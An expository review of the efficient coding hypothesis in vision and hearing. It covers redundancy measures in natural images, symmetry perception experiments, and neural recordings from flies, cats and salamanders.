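Redundancy is hard to measure directly because even a patch of 7 by 7 pixels with 256 grey levels has about $10^{118}$ possible states. *Lower bounds on the redundancy of natural images* (Hosseini, Sinz and Bethge, 2010) describes the usual approach, which is to estimate the total dependence in patches of increasing size and divide by the number of pixels. This estimate converges slowly because a patch leaves out some neighbours of the pixels at its edge. In a row of pixels where each depends only on the one before and shares 1 bit with it, a patch of 10 contains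 9 bits of dependence, or 0.9 per pixel. Measuring how much information one pixel shares with a growing neighbourhood gives the correct value of 1 bit once the neighbourhood includes the previous pixel. The paper uses this second measure, but for real images it still gives only a lower bound.

### How little orientation adds

Independent component analysis and sparse coding both learn oriented filters from natural images, and many researchers took this as an explanation of the oriented cells in V1. Field had already argued that such cells suit natural images. He compared codes with as many model cells as pixels, and found that most of the variation was concentrated in the fewest cells when each cell responded to a band of frequencies 0.5 to 1.5 octaves wide, which he thought matched the tuning of real cells. However, varying how broadly the cells were tuned to orientation relative to frequency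 had only small effects.

Eichhorn and colleagues set out to measure how much redundancy the oriented filters remove. They used the multi-information, which extends mutual information to many signals:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_i H(y_i) - H(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

The second term is the joint entropy, which nobody can estimate reliably for image patches. But a reversible linear filter changes the joint entropy by a known amount, so the sets of filters can be scaled to make it the same for all of them. The difference in redundancy between two sets then depends only on the entropies of individual outputs, which are easy to estimate.

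They applied this to about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs taken around Bristol and in its botanical gardens. As a baseline, they used filters that removed all correlations but were otherwise random and had no regular shape. The table gives the dependence that each set removed, in bits per output:

| Filters | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random, decorrelating | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Centre and surround, decorrelating | 4.13 | 3.15 |
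| Principal components | 4.13 | 3.16 |
| Oriented, from independent component analysis | 4.20 | 3.20 |

Oriented filters therefore account for only 3.2 per cent of the total reduction in redundancy for colour images and 2.4 per cent for grey ones. Their advantage over filters shaped like retinal receptive fields is under 2 per cent. Larger patches gave much the same result. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, had tested patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels and found that independent component analysis never gained more than 2 per cent.

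Earlier papers had reported gains of about 20 per cent for grey images and over 100 per cent for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce those figures with the same colour photographs, and the earlier papers did not describe their estimation procedure clearly enough to show why. Another study had found an improvement of 15 to 20 per cent, but its images had first passed through a filter that removed much of the correlation, which made the remaining structure look more important.

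The oriented filters compressed image patches less well than principal components did. When Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the outputs of each and rebuilt the patches from them, the oriented filters needed up to 1 bit more per output to reach the same squared error. This test may have little relevance to vision, since an animal does not need to rebuild its retinal image pixel by pixel.

The gain is small because the outputs of the oriented filters remain dependent. Contrast varies greatly between patches, since some show clear sky and others show sunlit branches. A strong response in one filter suggests high contrast, so the other filters are more likely to respond strongly too, whatever their orientation. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of a decorrelated patch depends only on its overall contrast. It has two parameters, while the model behind the oriented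 filters has over 10,000 for colour patches. Yet for grey images, its improvement over random filters was more than three times that of the oriented filters.

Within linear models, efficient coding predicts filters that resemble V1 cells, but a saving of 2 or 3 per cent is a weak reason for the cortex to have oriented cells.

### Replies from nonlinear codes

Real neurons are not linear filters, and one nonlinear operation deals directly with contrast. In divisive normalization, a neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. A common version is

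$$r_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j x_j^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the output of a filter and $\sigma$ sets the contrast at which the pooled response reaches half its maximum. If contrast doubles across a whole patch, every $x_i$ doubles, but the responses change little once the sum is much larger than $\sigma^2$.

This reply supports the efficient coding hypothesis more than it supports redundancy reduction as the explanation for oriented filters. Eichhorn and colleagues cite preliminary results in which normalization and oriented filters together improved redundancy reduction by about 10 per cent. Normalization without oriented filters was only 2 per cent worse. Normalization also occurs in almost all neurons of the early visual system, so it cannot explain what is special about V1.

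Sinz and Bethge (2013) found in *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* that normalization with a fixed $\sigma$ is rather inefficient at removing the dependence that contrast creates, but works substantially better if $\sigma$ adapts over time.

Eichhorn and colleagues expected Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, which is more flexible than independent component analysis, to fit natural images at least about as well as their own contrast model, but nobody had yet compared the two. They also conceded that a few bits can matter a great deal to perception, since textures often differ in dependence beyond correlations. But the oriented filters do not seem to capture the dependence that matters, because patches drawn from the oriented-filter model looked no more natural than patches drawn from the random-filter model.

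Petrov and Zhaoping's results had led Zhaoping to doubt that removing such dependence was the main principle shaping cortical cells. Eichhorn and colleagues concluded only that oriented linear filters remove it poorly. Their conclusion is safer, since their measurements don't show how much of it a better nonlinear code might remove.

### Natural sounds and the auditory nerve

In *Efficient coding of natural sounds* (2002), Michael Lewicki used independent component analysis to learn filters from short stretches of sound. Animal calls, which hold steady pitches, produced long filters, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies. Brief sounds such as cracking twigs produced filters that became shorter and more broadly tuned as frequency rose.

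Lewicki compared these filters with fibres of the cat's auditory nerve by sharpness of tuning, a filter's centre frequency divided by its bandwidth. If every filter were 200 hertz wide, sharpness would rise from 5 at 1,000 hertz to 50 at 10,000 hertz. If bandwidth instead grew in proportion to frequency, sharpness would stay at 5. The filters learned from animal calls resemble the first pattern, and those learned from environmental sounds resemble the second. Real fibres fall between the two patterns, as do filters learned from both kinds of sound together.

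The match is impressive, but it depends on the mixture of sounds. Nobody knows how often the cat's ancestors heard each kind of sound or how much each kind mattered to them, so researchers have some freedom to choose a mixture that fits.

In *Efficient auditory coding* (2006), Evan Smith and Lewicki used a nonlinear code that describes a sound as a sum of features, each with its own strength and exact starting time. Their algorithm finds the feature that best matches the sound, subtracts it, and repeats this on what is left. The features learned from natural sounds started abruptly and died away gradually, much like the filters physiologists had measured in the cat. The code also represented sounds more efficiently than standard Fourier and wavelet codes, although part of this advantage may come from the exact timing rather than the shape of the features.

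Training on human speech alone gave similar features. Smith and Lewicki suggested that speech may have evolved to suit the mammalian ear, since the cat's ear did not evolve to hear speech. Or speech may simply contain a similar mixture of sounds, with steady vowels and brief consonants.

### What counts as a natural stimulus

The image that reaches an animal's retina differs from a photograph. Virgili and Marre point out that animals in the same place receive different images because their eyes and bodies differ. For example, some retinal cells respond to movement in one direction and respond best to a certain speed. That speed, measured across the retina, differs between mice and rabbits, but after allowing for eye size it corresponds to about the same speed across the visual field. Many four-legged animals also see sky in the upper half of the visual field and ground in the lower half,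 and the balance between the centre and surround of cells' receptive fields varies across the retina accordingly. Averaging over all photographs would hide these differences.

Even when people fix their gaze, their eyes drift slightly, which changes the statistics of the light reaching the retina over time. If the eye moves a small distance $\delta$ across stripes of frequency $f$ and amplitude $a$, the brightness at a receptor changes by up to about $2\pi f \delta a$. In natural images $a$ falls roughly as $1/f$, so the change is about the same for coarse and fine stripes, as long as the movement is small compared with the width of the stripes. Kuang and colleagues reported in 2012 that human eye drift has this whitening effect on natural scenes. Some of the decorrelation that theorists had attributed to the retina may therefore happen before any neuron responds.

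Walking makes the image move rhythmically, and an animal chasing prey receives different input from one standing still and watching for predators. Virgili and Marre call for separate collections of natural stimuli for different species, especially birds and aquatic animals. Researchers can now track an animal's body and eyes and reconstruct what its retina receives during a task. This makes the choice of stimulus less arbitrary, but how often something appears still does not determine how much it matters to the animal.

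Better measurements of the input would still not show that a nervous system uses the redundancy in it. A camera's sensor receives the same $1/f^2$ images as an eye, but it records every pixel separately and removes none of the redundancy. Kersten's experiment comes closest to showing such use, because people could not have filled in the missing pixels without relying on some regularities of images. It does not show where in the brain this happens, or whether any relay removes redundancy from the signal. An animal can also benefit from regularities without compressing anything, as a bird does in one of Barlow's examples when it picks its own species' song out of noise.

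## Experiments on how people see and remember regular patterns

If the brain stores regular patterns in a shortened form, people should remember them better than irregular ones. Attneave tested this in *Symmetry, Information, and Memory for Patterns* (1955), using patterns of dots in the cells of a grid. Symmetry roughly halves the information in a pattern, so he could compare symmetrical patterns with irregular ones that had either the same number of cells or the same amount of information. For example, a symmetrical 6 by 6 grid has 18 free cells, so it contains half as much information as an irregular 6 by 6 grid and the same amount as an irregular 3 by 6 grid.

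When symmetrical and irregular patterns had the same number of cells, people remembered the symmetrical ones better, as Attneave's theory predicts. When the patterns contained the same amount of information, this advantage disappeared, and people tended to do better on the irregular patterns, which had fewer cells. Memory therefore depends on the number of cells as well as the information content. One possible reason is that someone reproducing a symmetrical pattern still has to place every dot, including those that symmetry makes predictable, and can misplace any of them.

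According to *Predicting perceived visual complexity of abstract patterns using computational measures*, the psychologist Susan Chipman found that patterns seem more complex when they have more elements and simpler when they have structure, mostly symmetry. In *The importance of symmetry and complexity in the evaluation of complexity*, Day (1968) had people rate irregular polygons with 4 to 160 sides and symmetrical ones with 10 to 90 sides, both for complexity and for how much they liked them. Symmetry influenced both ratings, but not in the same way as complexity did. This suggests that symmetry does more than reduce the amount of information, because otherwise it should have had the same effect as removing sides.

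People may also need more time to use structure than to notice how many elements there are. Aksentijevic, Duffy and colleagues (*In plain sight*, 2020) showed 23 volunteers strips of 13 black and white squares. In half the strips, the changes of colour formed the same pattern from either end, although the strip did not look symmetrical. The volunteers rated these strips as simpler than the others when they saw them for 1.5 seconds, but not for 0.75 seconds. The difference between the two durations was only just statistically significant.

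Later experiments confirm that symmetry helps memory. In *Older Adults Benefit from Symmetry, but Not Semantic Availability*, Hamilton, Brown and Rossi-Arnaud (2018) gave people three seconds to study a grid and then had them remember it for two more seconds. Older adults remembered less than younger ones, but both groups benefited from symmetry. In *Symmetry and spatial ability enhance change detection in visuospatial structures*, He, Rathbun and colleagues (2022) found that symmetry also helps people notice changes.

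In *The influence of visual symmetry on the encoding of objects*, de Kuijer, Deregowski and McGeorge had people reproduce simple flat shapes. Reproductions of symmetrical shapes were often symmetrical even when the shape itself was wrong. People therefore seem to remember that a figure is symmetrical separately from its details, much as the code for symmetrical grids uses a marker for symmetry.

### Good patterns and their alternatives

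In *Good Patterns Have Few Alternatives*, Garner (1970) used his idea that people judge a pattern by its set to explain the good figures of Gestalt psychology. He argued that a pattern looks good if its set is small. He and D. E. Clement had tested this in 1963 with patterns of five dots in a 3-by-3 grid. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, the goodness of each of the 90 patterns that leave no row or column empty.

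Garner put two patterns in the same set if rotating or reflecting one produces the other. There are eight ways to rotate or reflect a square grid, if one counts leaving it alone. If $k$ of them leave a pattern unchanged, the pattern has $8/k$ different versions, and specifying which version it is takes $\log_2(8/k)$ bits:

| Versions in the set | Bits to specify the version | Number of patterns | Rated goodness |
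|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Very good |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | Intermediate |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | Poor |

The two patterns with no other version are a plus sign and a diagonal cross. Most patterns with four versions have one axis of symmetry, and those with eight have none. A pattern shaped like the letter Z has no axis of symmetry, but it has four versions because half a turn leaves it unchanged. People rated it about as good as the other patterns with four versions, so Garner thought that the number of versions mattered more than symmetry.

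Hamada, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *A group theoretical model of symmetry cognition*, found that the number of alternatives does not fully explain a pattern's goodness. Students rated patterns of 21 dots from 1 to 9. Patterns with one axis of symmetry averaged 6.1 for goodness, and patterns whose only symmetry was a half-turn averaged 5.6, although both kinds have four alternatives. On a hexagonal grid, however, Hamada had earlier found that rotational symmetry mattered more than mirror symmetry. Mixing filled and open dots made mirror-symmetrical patterns seem more complex but no less good, so goodness is not just the opposite of complexity.

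Garner's result supports Attneave's idea that good figures are redundant, but it does not show that people's judgements follow how often patterns occur. Each of the 90 patterns appeared equally often, so by Shannon's measure each carried $\log_2 90$, or about 6.5 bits. The smaller sets exist only in the minds of the people judging, and Garner chose rotation and reflection to define them because they seemed natural for a square grid.

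Choosing the set of alternatives is harder for patterns in time. Garner and his colleagues played repeating sequences of eight notes on two buzzers and asked people to tap along once they heard a pattern. Each sequence has eight possible starting points, so by an objective count they all have the same number of alternatives, but listeners heard only some of these points as beginnings. They needed an average of 22 notes for sequences with two acceptable beginnings, 34 for those with three, and 104 for the hardest sequence, which had six. However, Garner found the number of beginnings from the listeners' own responses, so a higher number could be a result of the sequence being hard to organise rather than the cause.

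### How efficiently people detect symmetry

Detection, unlike a rating, can be measured against an absolute standard, the best performance possible. In *The versatility and absolute efficiency of detecting mirror symmetry in random dot displays* (1979), Barlow and B. C. Reeves showed people random dots, some of which had a mirror partner on the other side of an axis. They compared people's performance with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best use of all the available evidence.

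Even an ideal observer makes mistakes if chance affects how many dots have partners. Suppose that a display contains 50 pairs of dots. In one kind of display, each pair is symmetrical with probability 0.5, and in the other with probability 0.7. The average numbers of symmetrical pairs are 25 and 35, but each varies with a standard deviation of about 3.4. The difference divided by the standard deviation is called $d'$, and here it is 2.95 for an observer who counts every symmetrical pair. Efficiency is

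$$F = \left(\frac{d'_{\text{human}}}{d'_{\text{ideal}}}\right)^2$$

A human observer with an efficiency of 50 per cent would have a $d'$ of 2.09, the same as an ideal observer using only 25 of the 50 pairs. If the two kinds of display were equally common, an ideal observer using all 50 pairs would identify 93 per cent correctly and the human 85 per cent.

Barlow reported in *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* (1980) that people detect mirror symmetry in random dots with an efficiency of up to 50 per cent. He concluded that the mechanisms responsible are not crude. According to van der Helm's *Symmetry perception*, Barlow and Reeves found that people still detect symmetry quite well when matching dots are slightly out of place.

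A system that discards redundancy can still be good at noticing it. Jenkins (1982), in *Redundancy in the perception of bilateral symmetry in dot textures*, quotes Barlow and Reeves as saying that if one half of an object mirrors the other, "one half need not be described at all". The brain can leave out half of the description only after it has found that the halves match. Rainville and Kingdom (2002) likewise treat finding symmetry as detecting redundancy between elements. Marking a figure as symmetrical shortens the code and also makes the symmetry explicit. The retina is unlikely to remove this kind of redundancy, because its receptive fields compare neighbouring points while mirror partners can be far apart.

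Symmetry is also informative in itself. In Barlow's later view, redundancy provides knowledge about the surroundings, and matching halves are evidence of a common cause. If this is why people group symmetrical parts together, they should group them more strongly when the match is more elaborate, because elaborate matches are less likely to arise by chance.

*Redundant Symmetry Influences Perceptual Grouping (as Measured by Rotational Linkage)* (2017) describes a test of this prediction. Observers watched two sloping lines, one the mirror image of the other, rotate in depth on a screen. The direction of rotation was ambiguous, and observers held down a switch whenever the lines seemed to turn in opposite directions. When the lines were bent instead of straight, they seemed to turn together more of the time. Bent lines that did not mirror each other did not show this increase. Lines with four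 segments did not produce a significantly larger effect than lines with two, so the effect may soon reach a limit.

People also seem to register less detail in symmetrical patterns. *Symmetry leads to lack of attention* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports research at the Australian National University in which the more symmetrical a pattern of dots was, the more people underestimated the number of dots. People would make this error if they took in only part of the pattern and inferred the rest, but the finding does not show that they stored a shorter description.

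### Equal savings, unequal visibility

How easily people notice a regularity is not proportional to the information it saves. Mirror symmetry and repetition both halve the number of free cells in a grid, so each saves 18 bits in a grid of 6 by 6 cells. However, *Blobs strengthen repetition but weaken symmetry* (2003) cites several experiments in which people were much more sensitive to symmetry.

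Suppose instead that every cell on the right is the opposite colour, black or white, to its mirror partner. The right half is still completely predictable, and the saving is still 18 bits. But van der Helm reports that in chequered patterns of this kind, people seem able to find the regularity only by working it out, not by seeing it directly. When the patterns consist of separate black and white dots on a grey background, giving partners opposite colours makes little difference. How easily people see a regularity therefore depends on the kind of pattern it appears in as well as on how many bits it saves.

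People usually detect symmetry about a vertical axis most easily, then about a horizontal axis, and then about a sloping one, although van der Helm notes that some experiments found no difference or even the opposite. In a square grid, vertical and horizontal symmetry save the same number of bits if all symmetrical grids are equally likely. Efficient coding could still explain the advantage of the vertical axis if vertical symmetry is more common in nature, as it plausibly is, since most animals' bodies are symmetrical about a vertical axis. But that explanation depends on how common each kind of symmetry is, which has to be measured separately.

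Jenkins showed that the position of the matching parts also matters. Three people watched flickering textures in which a computer plotted new pairs of dots thousands of times a second. They could usually tell a texture from random dots even if only a strip around the axis, between 0.14 and 0.22 degrees wide, was symmetrical. (A centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away spans about 1 degree.) Symmetry more than about half a degree from the axis on either side made no difference to their performance, whether the whole texture was 3, 5 or 7 degrees wide. In the widest texture, they therefore ignored more than four fifths of the symmetrical area, even though the information that symmetry saves grows with the area.

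Later results cast doubt on the idea that people use a strip of fixed width. Van der Helm describes data from Rainville and Kingdom suggesting that the region people use contains about 18 elements, however far apart they are. But someone who used only 18 out of 100 dots could not reach an efficiency of 50 per cent, and Barlow and Reeves had found that people use the outer parts of a display quite effectively. People probably use pairs both near the axis and far from it, but rely more on the near ones.

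The distance between matching cells could explain part of the advantage of symmetry over repetition. In a 6 by 6 grid, matching cells are one, three or five columns apart if the pattern is symmetrical, and always three columns apart if it is repeated. The average distance is the same, but only the symmetrical grid has matching cells that touch, and people could start by comparing those.

People can also recognise a figure as symmetrical when its image on the retina is not. In *Symmetry Based on Figure Halves*, Szlyk, Rock and Fisher (1997) had 64 people judge whether figures were symmetrical. Some saw the figures from straight ahead, and others from an angle of 65 degrees, where a symmetrical figure casts an asymmetrical image on the retina. Some of the figures cast a symmetrical image only from that angle. With both eyes open and the screen's edges in view, people judged the real figure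 correctly 84 per cent of the time from straight ahead and 70 per cent of the time from the side. When they looked from the side with one eye through a pinhole, which removed most of the cues to depth, they were right only 39 per cent of the time.

People were therefore judging the shape they perceived rather than the image on the retina. This fits Attneave's suggestion that an economical description would give the pattern as seen from the front and add its slant. The result also means that the brain detects at least some symmetry after it has allowed for slant, at a stage well beyond the relays that Barlow's 1961 paper mainly discussed.

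### Replies from structural theories

Supporters of description length can explain many of these differences by choosing a suitable language. If the instruction to reflect is shorter than the instruction to copy, a symmetrical figure has a shorter description than a repeated one. But the difference in length between the two instructions stays the same however large the figure is, while the saving from repetition grows. A repeated grid of 12 by 12 cells saves 72 bits, four times as many as one of 6 by 6. A theory based on savings therefore implies that repetition should become easier to detect as the repeated parts gain elements, but van der Helm reports that it becomes harder.

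Structural information theory avoids this problem by counting relationships instead of bits. Van der Helm and Leeuwenberg based their way of counting on how a regularity can grow. One can extend a symmetrical pattern by adding a single pair of matching dots, but to extend a repeated pattern, one has to add a whole new copy. Symmetry therefore consists of relationships between points, and repetition of relationships between blocks. The strength of a regularity is

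$$W = \frac{E}{n}$$

where $E$ is the number of such relationships and $n$ is the number of elements. A symmetrical pattern of 36 dots has 18 pairs and a $W$ of 0.5. A pattern of 36 dots in two identical halves has one relationship and a $W$ of 0.03.

Unlike an information count, the formula predicts that symmetry should be equally easy to detect however many dots there are, since $E$ grows with $n$, and that repetition should become harder to detect as each copy gets larger. Experiments broadly support both predictions, although the number of dots affects how easily people detect symmetry in patterns with fewer than about 20 dots.

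The theory also covers imperfect symmetry. If a display has $R$ symmetrical pairs and $N$ unpaired dots, then $E = R$ and $n = 2R + N$. If detectability is proportional to $W$, it follows that

$$d' = \frac{g}{2 + N/R}$$

where $g$ is a constant that the experimenter fits to the data. Adding 40 unpaired dots to 20 pairs should halve $d'$. Van der Helm found that this equation fits Barlow and Reeves's data almost perfectly. But Barlow and two colleagues had reached the same equation in 1987 for another kind of pattern, using the statistics of detecting signals in noise. A good fit therefore cannot show that people represent symmetry in the way the structural theory proposes.

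The other kind of pattern was the Glass pattern, which consists of many randomly placed pairs of dots, with the dots in each pair lined up in a consistent direction. People detect these patterns about as well as symmetry. The theory predicts this because each added pair contributes one relationship. Laying a slightly shifted copy of some random dots over the original makes a simple Glass pattern, so the pattern is a repetition whose partners are close together. This suggests that distance is a large part of what makes ordinary repetition hard to see. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 1987 experiment each dot had six to ten unrelated dots closer to it than its partner.

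People detect Glass patterns as well as they detect symmetry, although symmetry clearly matters more to an animal's survival. Van der Helm suggests that evolution selected a general mechanism for finding regularities, which detects irrelevant ones as well as important ones. If so, how easily people see a regularity need not depend on how common it is in nature, which would be a difficulty for the efficient coding hypothesis.

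The structural theory relies on exact matches between elements, so it cannot explain why people detect symmetry when the paired dots have opposite colours. Models that blur the image and then compare the positions of the blobs explain this better. The structural theory also predicts detection better than it predicts judgements of goodness. Patterns with three axes of symmetry tend to be harder to detect than patterns with two, as the theory implies, but Hamada and colleagues found that people who had time to look gave higher goodness ratings to patterns with more axes.

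### Sensitivity to the textures of natural images

Most experiments on symmetry do not measure how often symmetry occurs in what people see, so they cannot test whether perception is adapted to its frequency. In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014) studied regularities that they could measure in photographs. They reduced natural images to black and white pixels and examined 2 by 2 blocks. Some of their statistics describe pairs of pixels, such as how often neighbours match, while others involve three pixels or all four. The four-pixel statistic measures how often a block has an even number of white pixels. A texture can be strongly regular by this measure even though every pair of pixels is uncorrelated, like the signals $x$, $y$ and $xy$ described earlier.

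Researchers made artificial textures, each with a different statistical regularity among neighboring pixels, and measured how strong the regularity had to be before people could see it. People were most sensitive to the statistics that vary most from one natural image patch to another. The statistics for pairs of pixels varied most and were the easiest to see, followed by the statistic for four pixels and then those for three. The efficient coding hypothesis predicted dozens of separately measured sensitivity values.

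This seems to contradict the whitening that theorists had derived for the retina. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* explains that whitening works best when most of the noise arises in the output. When the input is noisy, concentrating on signals that vary widely works better, as in the retinal model for dim light.

For textures, noise comes from estimating a statistic from a small patch. If a patch contains 100 independent blocks, each scoring $+1$ or $-1$ with roughly equal probability, the average score has a sampling error of about 0.1. If the true average varies between natural patches with a standard deviation of 0.3, the signal has nine times the variance of the noise, and the patch provides $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 9)$, or 1.66 bits, about the true average. If the standard deviation is only 0.02, the patch provides 0.03 bits. An animal with limited resources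 would therefore benefit from devoting them to the statistic that varies more.

Critics can point out that efficient coding now predicts both that the brain should compress variable signals and that it should emphasise them. This flexibility is limited because, once researchers have chosen the source of noise, the theory has to predict many thresholds at once. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, a follow-up with several shades of grey, predicted that the threshold for each kind of texture would be inversely proportional to its standard deviation in natural images. The researchers fitted one overall scaling factor to the thresholds for 26 groups of textures, so they could not adjust the prediction for each group separately.

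These textures involve only small groups of pixels, and the results do not explain why people notice mirror symmetry. But the same method could test the claim that vertical symmetry is easy to see because it is common. Researchers would measure how much symmetry about each axis varies across natural images, then check whether people are most sensitive to the axis with the most variation.

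## Recordings from the fly's eye, the retina and the thalamus

Recordings from neurons test the hypothesis more directly than experiments on perception do. The simplest prediction to test this way is response equalisation, in which a neuron's response curve matches the cumulative distribution of its stimuli.

Laughlin tested this in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (1981), using cells in the fly's compound eye that receive signals directly from the photoreceptors. According to Atick, Laughlin first measured natural contrasts by scanning horizontally across dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, and derived the predicted curve from them. He then recorded from blowfly cells while the light suddenly rose or fell from a steady level. The average responses lay close to the curve. Atick called the agreement very good but gave no measure of it. Park and Pillow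 later found that a slightly different curve fits better.

Laughlin's result concerns one neuron at a time. A hundred neighbouring cells with the ideal curve could still all send the same message.

### Flat spectra in the thalamus

Signals can also be redundant over time, because the light at any point usually changes slowly. For coarse patterns in natural scenes, power falls roughly as the inverse square of temporal frequency. If a neuron removed this redundancy, its response would have equal power at all frequencies. Dan, Atick and Reid (1996) tested this in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* by recording from single neurons in the thalamus of anaesthetised cats while showing them films, including *Casablanca*, for 20 to 60 minutes.

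In 51 neurons, response power was nearly constant between 3 and 15 hertz. The smoothed spectra deviated from their midpoint by an average of 10.8 per cent. When the screen flickered with white noise, which has equal power at every frequency, the average deviation in 75 neurons was 50.7 per cent, and response power rose with frequency.

The white noise served as a control because a neuron that fires at random also has a flat spectrum. If random firing had caused the flat response to films, the response to white noise should have been flat too, but it rose with frequency. Dan and colleagues explain both results by how these neurons filter their input. Between 3 and 15 hertz, the power in natural scenes falls by a factor of about 25, while the neurons' sensitivity, measured as power, rises by about the same factor. These changes cancel for films, but white noise has equal power at all frequencies,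 so the response to it rises with the neurons' sensitivity.

To check this explanation, Dan and colleagues measured the receptive fields of 49 neurons with white noise and used them to predict the neurons' responses to eight short clips. The predicted and actual firing rates had an average correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.004 when the prediction was for a different clip. Responses to separate showings of the same clip matched each other only slightly better than the predictions matched the responses, so much of the error came from the neurons' own variability.

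Whitening failed below 3 hertz, probably because these neurons respond to a brief stimulus for less than 200 milliseconds, which is too short to detect very slow changes. It also failed above 15 hertz, where it would mostly have amplified noise. The experiment included only X-cells, the roughly linear type that the theory was designed for. The cats' eyes were also fixed in place, which removed the small drifts that alter natural input. Most importantly, a flat spectrum in each neuron does not show whether different neurons carry the same information.

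### Retinas that adapt within seconds

A code that suits average surroundings can work poorly on a gravel bank or in tall grass, and Barlow predicted that the code would change with the surroundings. In flies, the code can change within seconds. In recordings from fruit flies viewing contrasts taken from natural scenes, the cells Laughlin studied soon became more sensitive to signals they had been under-representing.

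Fairhall, Lewen and colleagues, in *Multiple timescales of adaptation in a neural code*, also found that adaptation in the fly's visual system maximises information about a changing stimulus, and that its speed is consistent with the best possible estimate of the stimulus's variance. Estimating the variance takes time because an accurate estimate needs many samples. An estimate from $n$ independent Gaussian samples is typically off by a fraction $\sqrt{2/n}$ of the true value, which is 20 per cent after 50 samples and 10 per cent after 200.

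Hosoya, Baccus and Meister (2005), in *Dynamic predictive coding by the retina*, tested whether the retina also adapts to correlations. They laid isolated salamander and rabbit retinas on an array of 61 electrodes and projected flickering patterns onto them. In one environment the whole field flickered together, so neighbouring points always matched. In the other, neighbouring squares of a chequerboard flickered in opposition. Each 13.5 seconds of adaptation ended with 1.5 seconds of neutral flicker, which they used to measure the cells' sensitivity to both patterns.

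After adapting to the chequerboard, one salamander cell was 0.57 times as sensitive to it as before and 1.4 times as sensitive to the uniform flicker. Its preference for the unfamiliar pattern had therefore risen by a factor of about 2.5. Later experiments changed other correlations:

| Difference between the two environments | Animal | Cells | Cells that adapted as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flicker or chequerboard | Salamander | 35 | 43% |
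| Horizontal or vertical bars | Salamander | 39 | 41% |
| Horizontal or vertical bars | Rabbit | 34 | 38% |
| Light level repeats or reverses after 60 milliseconds | Salamander | 34 | 44% |
| Which squares lead by 60 milliseconds | Salamander | 34 | 41% |

In seven cells measured for longer, the change had a time constant of about three seconds.

Fatigue in the bipolar cells, which carry signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells, seems too weak to explain these changes. It could shift a ganglion cell's preference if some of the bipolar cells that feed it preferred vertical bars and responded less after many of them, but bipolar cells are almost equally sensitive to both orientations. Hosoya and colleagues measured ten of them and calculated that their fatigue would change a ganglion cell's preference by less than 1 per cent, whereas the observed changes were typically by factors of 1.5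 to 2.5.

They proposed instead that inhibitory connections strengthen when they predict the ganglion cell's activity. Suppose that bipolar cell $j$ has activity $x_j$ and affects the ganglion cell's response $y$ through a fixed excitatory connection $b_j$ and a changeable connection $a_j$. Then

$$y = \sum_j (b_j + a_j)\,x_j, \qquad \tau\frac{da_j}{dt} = -a_j - \beta\,\langle y\,x_j\rangle$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of adaptation and $\beta$ its strength. If $x_j$ and $y$ usually rise together, $a_j$ becomes negative and subtracts the predictable part. When the connections settle, the cell's sensitivity to a pattern of strength $S$ is $1/(1+\beta S)$ times its original value. With $\beta S = 2$, sensitivity to the familiar pattern falls to a third, while sensitivity to an unrelated, absent pattern returns to its original value. The model also adapts three times as fast when this pattern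 appears as when it disappears. Animals from flies to humans do adapt faster to stronger stimulation than to weaker.

The adaptation disappeared when Hosoya and colleagues blocked inhibition with drugs, as their model predicts. But they had not observed the changeable connections directly. Later research found ganglion cells that receive excitatory inputs tuned to different orientations, and inhibition lets through only the first part of each input. So the retina may use more than one mechanism.

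These results only partly confirm Barlow's prediction. For any given change, more than half the cells did not adapt significantly, and preferences shifted by a factor of 3 at most, whereas an ideal encoder could completely suppress a perfectly predictable pattern. Adaptation also complicates reversible coding, because the brain cannot reconstruct the stimulus from a changing code unless it tracks which version is in use. Hosoya and colleagues argued that the brain does not need to reconstruct the stimulus, and that adaptation removes signals that are less useful for behaviour.

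### How ON and OFF cells share the image

Efficient coding has been more successful at predicting how the retina arranges its ganglion cells. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) simulated a population of noisy neurons and adjusted their filters and response curves to send as much information as possible about natural images while penalizing impulses. The neurons divided into ON and OFF cells with centres and surrounds, and each group covered the whole image. OFF cells were smaller and more numerous, as Virgili and Marre say they often are in real retinas.

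In natural scenes, a few very bright points raise the average brightness, so most points are darker than average. In a patch with brightnesses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, for example, the average is 2 and three of the four points are below it. This may explain why more cells respond to dark points than to bright ones.

The two groups also have to cover the same space. If an ON cell and an OFF cell have the same centre, activity in one usually means the other is silent, and the gaps between centres get less coverage. Roy and colleagues (2021) found that the two grids are offset in real retinas, which lets the cells sample more places. But Virgili and Marre also cite calculations by Jun and colleagues (2021) in which the best alignment depends on the noise in the input, so a convincing test requires measuring the noise as well as the grids.

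### Ganglion cells that repeat each other

Even well-spaced grids can send overlapping information. Researchers measure the overlap between two neurons, A and B, by comparing what each says about the stimulus, $S$, with what they say together:

$$\text{overlap} = I(A;S) + I(B;S) - I(A,B;S)$$

The two fibres described earlier signal the same flash with independent errors. Their overlap is 0.320 bits, or 60 per cent of the information one fibre carries.

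Using both artificial and natural stimuli, Puchalla and colleagues reported in 2005 that salamander ganglion cells carry significantly overlapping information even when they are up to half a millimetre apart. The overlap between two neighbours was usually moderate, but each cell shared information with many others, so the population represented the visual information about ten times over. Each point in the salamander's visual field falls within about 60 receptive fields, so many cells can encode the same information.

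Tenfold repetition is a serious problem for the idea that the optic nerve carries a compressed message with almost no redundancy. It is less of a problem for efficient coding with noise, under which some repetition is needed. Deciding whether tenfold is wasteful would require knowing how much the best code would repeat under the same noise.

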